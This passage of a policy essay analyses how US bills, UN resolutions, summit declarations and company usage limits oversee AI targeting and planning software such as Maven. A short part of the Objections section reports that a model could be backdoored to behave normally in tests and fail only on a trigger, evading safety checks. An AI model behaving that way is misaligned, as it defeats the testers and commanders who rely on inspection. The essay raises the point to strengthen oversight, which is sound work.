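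The proposals differ most in the systems they cover. The table draws on the Arms Control Association, Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026), Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*, and Senator Mark Kelly's bills *To establish requirements for human judgment in the use of force* (2026) and *Warfighter Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Preparedness Act of 2026*.

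| Proposal | What it would cover | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly's bill on human judgment | Autonomous weapon systems, according to its title | Human judgment in the use of force |
| Senate committee text | Autonomous weapons and military AI | Supervision, a way to stop the system, records of how it selects targets, and a store of incident reports |
| Gillibrand's bill | "High-consequence decisions," including support for lethal targeting and cyber operations with outside effects | A designated person with documented authority and a practical ability to override the system |
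| House amendment | AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on force, including operational planning | A new or revised Pentagon policy |
| Kelly's bill with Senator Tom Cotton | AI in the armed forces generally | A study of its effects on skills and readiness |

The House amendment fits command software best. It would clearly cover a program like Thunderforge, which drafts plans, whereas a staff could argue that the program is not "lethal targeting support" under Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill. The Senate committee's requirement to keep records of target selection would also be valuable, since investigators could see what a program recommended and why. Some of the committee's other safeguards, such as a backup for manual control, make more sense for machines like drones than for planning programs, which don't steer anything.

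None of these proposals was law by the end of November. War on the Rocks reports that the House passed its version of the authorization act in July, but that Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version the same month in protest over the war with Iran. Negotiators were still working on a joint text in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. The elections on 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, which puts Reed in line to chair the Senate committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). His ideas could therefore return even if the negotiators drop them.

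Small Wars Journal calls Gillibrand's bill the first comprehensive statutory framework for military AI, and DeSilver, in *Senate seeks to expand, restrict AI use with Department of Defense*, makes a similar claim for the Coons-Reed bill. The two claims conflict, but both imply that the United States has no general statute on military AI yet.

### Declarations and summits

Governments have discussed military AI more broadly since 2023, but none of the results is legally binding or includes inspections. In resolution 79/239 of December 2024, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI, with a focus on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. He reported in June 2025, and a follow-up resolution later that year arranged informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. These steps put command software on the UN's agenda.

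The United States led a political declaration on military AI in 2023, and 51 countries had signed it by that November. The declaration calls for senior officials to oversee AI with high-consequence applications, of which weapons are one example. Erskine and Miller, who edited a journal issue on AI and the decision to go to war, therefore seem to overstate when they describe it as entirely about weapon systems. The declaration also calls for training against automation bias, which matters at least as much for people who read recommendations as for people who launch weapons. Each government decides for itself whether it has complied.

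The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have also widened the discussion. The second, held in Seoul in 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action" that 61 states supported. Erskine and Miller note that the blueprint opens by mentioning command and control, intelligence and logistics as well as military operations, and that it lists miscalculation and escalation among the risks.

Support shrank at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and that the United States and China did not. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, an article from the Canadian peace organization Project Ploughshares, describes both countries as disengaged from many efforts to govern military AI. Rules that leave out the two countries with the most advanced military AI don't restrict Maven, though they can still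 shape what those countries' allies do.

### What attracts attention

Command software gets more public attention than the rules suggest, but that attention mostly concerns targeting. Reports about Lavender in 2024 prompted public argument about software that recommends targets, and the strike in Minab led to questions from Congress about Maven. In June 2025, Blanchard and Bruun reported that some policymakers and civil society groups were calling for an international response to decision-support systems, although no forum was devoted to one.

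Erskine and Miller observe that scholars and policymakers still concentrate on AI used in fighting wars, which includes target recommendation as well as autonomous weapons. They argue that AI used in deciding whether to start a war gets far less attention because people associate harm with the weapon and not with an earlier assessment, the same software often has civilian uses, and governments hold these deliberations in secret. They concede that the direct use of AI in such decisions is still speculative. As editors of a collection on the subject, they have some incentive to stress its neglect, but their explanation is plausible and would also apply to software for planning a campaign.

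Advocacy in Washington follows a similar pattern. In a June letter to the armed services committees, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Congress to ensure that service members have the final decision over lethal autonomous weapons. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) described Kelly's provision as a way to keep human authority over lethal force. After the elections, Tech Policy Press began tracking what lawmakers promised to investigate. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), its list covers AI companies, chips, data centers, surveillance and other topics, but does not name military planning software.

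### Anthropic's limits

A company, Anthropic, set two of the best-known limits on military AI. In February 2026, during a contract dispute with the Pentagon, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to ARI, the Pentagon wanted to preserve its full capabilities and would not accept the company's guardrails. Anthropic sued the administration in March. The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026) accuses the Pentagon of trying to blacklist companies that insisted on safeguards.

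Anthropic's two limits allowed planning support. Amodei's statement listed operational planning and intelligence analysis among Claude's existing work for the department. Neither limit barred Claude's reported ranking of targets in Maven, as long as people approved the strikes.

One can argue for drawing the line there, because a company can define a weapon that fires by itself more easily than it can define excessive reliance on advice, and commanders would not accept a supplier's veto over ordinary staff work. But Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons on the grounds that current models were not reliable enough. That unreliability also matters in planning if staff have no time to check a model's recommendations.

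OpenAI has adopted similar limits. Its principles of July 2026 rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The restriction on decisions could cover software at rest, such as a cyber defense program that disables a foreign server by itself. It seems to leave out advice that a person has to act on, because it covers only automated decisions.

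Such contracts bind the customer, but they cover only one company's products, and a supplier may be unable to see how a classified headquarters uses those products. The dispute also influenced what Congress wrote. Bloomberg Law connects the Senate draft's limits on lethal force and domestic surveillance, the two subjects Anthropic had chosen, to the concerns about the company's technology.

### A five-second rule

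ARI's April paper proposes a remedy narrower than the problem it describes. It argues that the urgent problem is the spread of modern AI into more kinds of military work, and it describes Maven's target recognition as a non-lethal application with lethal implications. Yet its main proposal is that Congress should require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could obtain waivers, and defensive systems that cannot wait would be exempt.

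The group bases the five-second figure on research suggesting that people gain almost no useful understanding of a situation in less than about three seconds, and little more after about seven. Some of that research concerns drivers of automated cars, and an operator deciding whether a radar track is an airliner may need longer. The group also says that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot properly assess and override a recommendation. Five seconds is therefore a weak safeguard even for weapons, although the group describes it as only a minimum.

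The rule would barely constrain planning software. It takes effect just before an attack, but the software may have settled the target list hours earlier. Even if Congress applied the rule to each item on such a list, one analyst could still approve 1,000 targets in less than an hour and a half, and the 20-second approvals that Israeli officers described would easily comply.

The group's other proposal would help more. Before awarding a contract, the Pentagon would require evidence that an AI system was robust and explainable, and a record of its training data, known failures and unsuitable uses. This could apply to planning software as well as drones. For example, if the record showed that a program's training data included nothing from mountainous country, a staff in the mountains would know to check its output more carefully.

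### Three ways to extend the rules

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose extending Directive 3000.09 to decision-support systems. The new text would require a named individual to be accountable for each engagement in which AI helped generate the target or recommended force. Staff would have to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of targeting, keep readable records of the software's reasoning, and obtain a legal review of the software as a means or method of warfare. They also recommend more testing, purchasing standards and better training.

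The review requirement would have the greatest effect. Suppose each target must be checked at three stages, and a proper check takes one analyst ten minutes. Ten analysts could review 200 targets in a ten-hour shift and would need 50 hours to review 1,000. In practice, the rule would limit the headquarters to 200 targets per shift unless it hired more analysts. Commanders would object, but human approval is meaningless unless the number of targets is limited to what the available people can check. The reassuring explanations in Payne's simulated nuclear crises suggest that the readable records are a weaker safeguard.

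For international rules, Blanchard and Bruun set out three options without choosing one:

- **Add decision-support systems to the weapons talks.** Diplomats could use ten years of work on human control. But the talks concern weapons based on any technology, whereas worries about decision support are mainly about AI. Diplomats would have to address either a few systems that closely resemble weapons or a range too wide to discuss in detail.
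- **Start a separate process.** It could consider surveillance, human rights and lessons from civilian AI. It would need time and new expertise, and it might contradict the weapons rules where the two kinds of system overlap.
- **Take no specific approach.** Governments would rely on general discussions of military AI. This is flexible, but it tends to produce broad principles with few detailed safeguards.

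Governments are in effect taking the option of having no specific approach to planning software. Adding it to the weapons talks has become less attractive since the November decision in Geneva, because any government that wanted the experts to fail could use up their two years with a long argument about it. A separate process would avoid that risk, but without the United States and China it would mostly set standards for other countries.

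Oversight can instead depend on what a system influences, rather than on whether it is a weapon. The House amendment takes this approach, as do Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*. They would require closer oversight of a system that meets two conditions. It must depend on machine learning in a way that creates risks specific to AI, such as failure in unfamiliar surroundings, and it must contribute with some autonomy to decisions or advice about lethal force, whether or not a person supervises it.

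Their list of existing systems includes Maven and Lavender as well as drones, so their test treats the rocket-launcher program the same way whether it runs on a server or an aircraft. But they classify all these systems as lethal autonomous weapons, and a critic could object that Maven doesn't fire anything. "AI that influences the use of force" would be a more accurate label. The machine-learning condition also excludes older software and databases, including whichever record was wrong about the school in Minab. A rule based only on influence would include them, but it would cover far more systems.

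### Objections

The most obvious difficulty is breadth, because almost anything in a headquarters can "materially influence" an operation. Blanchard and Bruun point out that decision-support systems include tools for maintenance, supply and humanitarian work as well as targeting. The remedy is to set different duties for different functions. Software that proposes targets, estimates civilian harm or assigns forces to attacks could need outside review before use, while a tool for scheduling tankers might need only ordinary testing and a log. Some cases would remain disputed, but officials already have to make similar decisions, such as whether a self-propelled sea mine counts as a mine.

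Software also changes more often than weapons do. A program with weekly updates would need 52 reviews a year if each update required one, and a review of an old version could give false confidence. Reviewers could instead approve the method of updating and have the program tested on a fixed set of past cases after each change. If an update raised the error rate from 2 to 4 percent, the program would make about 20 mistakes in 500 cases instead of 10, which testers would probably notice. But they would probably miss a new problem with schools beside naval bases if the set contained only two such schools. Automatic tests can therefore replace most repeat reviews, but people still have to choose the cases and investigate unexpected failures.

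Governments could not easily verify each other's compliance with a treaty on planning programs, because they cannot count the programs by satellite. This is a strong objection to an agreement that gives an advantage to whoever cheats. The objection also applies to autonomous weapons, since a software update could remove the need for human approval without changing how a drone looks. It is much weaker against domestic rules, because an American inspector with the right clearance can examine an American headquarters' records, and a country benefits from finding its own targeting mistakes whether or not its rivals look for theirs.

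Inspection has technical limits too. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that someone could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests and fails only when a particular trigger appears. Research suggests that such hidden behavior can survive standard safety measures. Oversight would have to combine testing with monitoring during operations and control over who can alter the model.

The last objection is that delay leads to deaths, and sometimes it is right. If a program would save one life a day, keeping it out of use for a 60-day review would lead to 60 deaths. If one such program in ten has a hidden flaw that would kill 300 people, and the review always finds it, the review would prevent an average of only 30 deaths. But the armed forces could use the program during the review for work that people have time to check. If that reduced the deaths from delay to 20, the review would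 be worthwhile. A waiver for urgent cases, like the one in Directive 3000.09, would also help, provided someone reviewed the software afterward.

### Whether other oversight fills the gap

The fourth premise is mostly correct for the United States, but it is too absolute. Command software must follow ethical principles and security rules, and its major models should be assessed by 2028. None of these measures clearly requires an independent official to approve a targeting or planning program before a staff relies on it, or to measure how many of its mistakes the staff catches. Most weapons don't need senior approval either, so the gap in oversight is widest between command software and the few autonomous weapons that do.

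International oversight of autonomous weapons and command software differs mainly in how much attention diplomats have given each. They have spent far longer on the weapons but have produced no binding treaty on them, and the general law of war applies to attacks planned with any software.

This assessment of the United States could change quickly. If the final authorization act includes the House amendment's wording, the Pentagon will have to write a policy for software that influences the use of force. The framework due in June 2027 could also introduce serious tests of staffs and software together. Either could still fall short, because the Pentagon would write its own policy and assess its own systems, and its independent test office may have only a third of its former budget.
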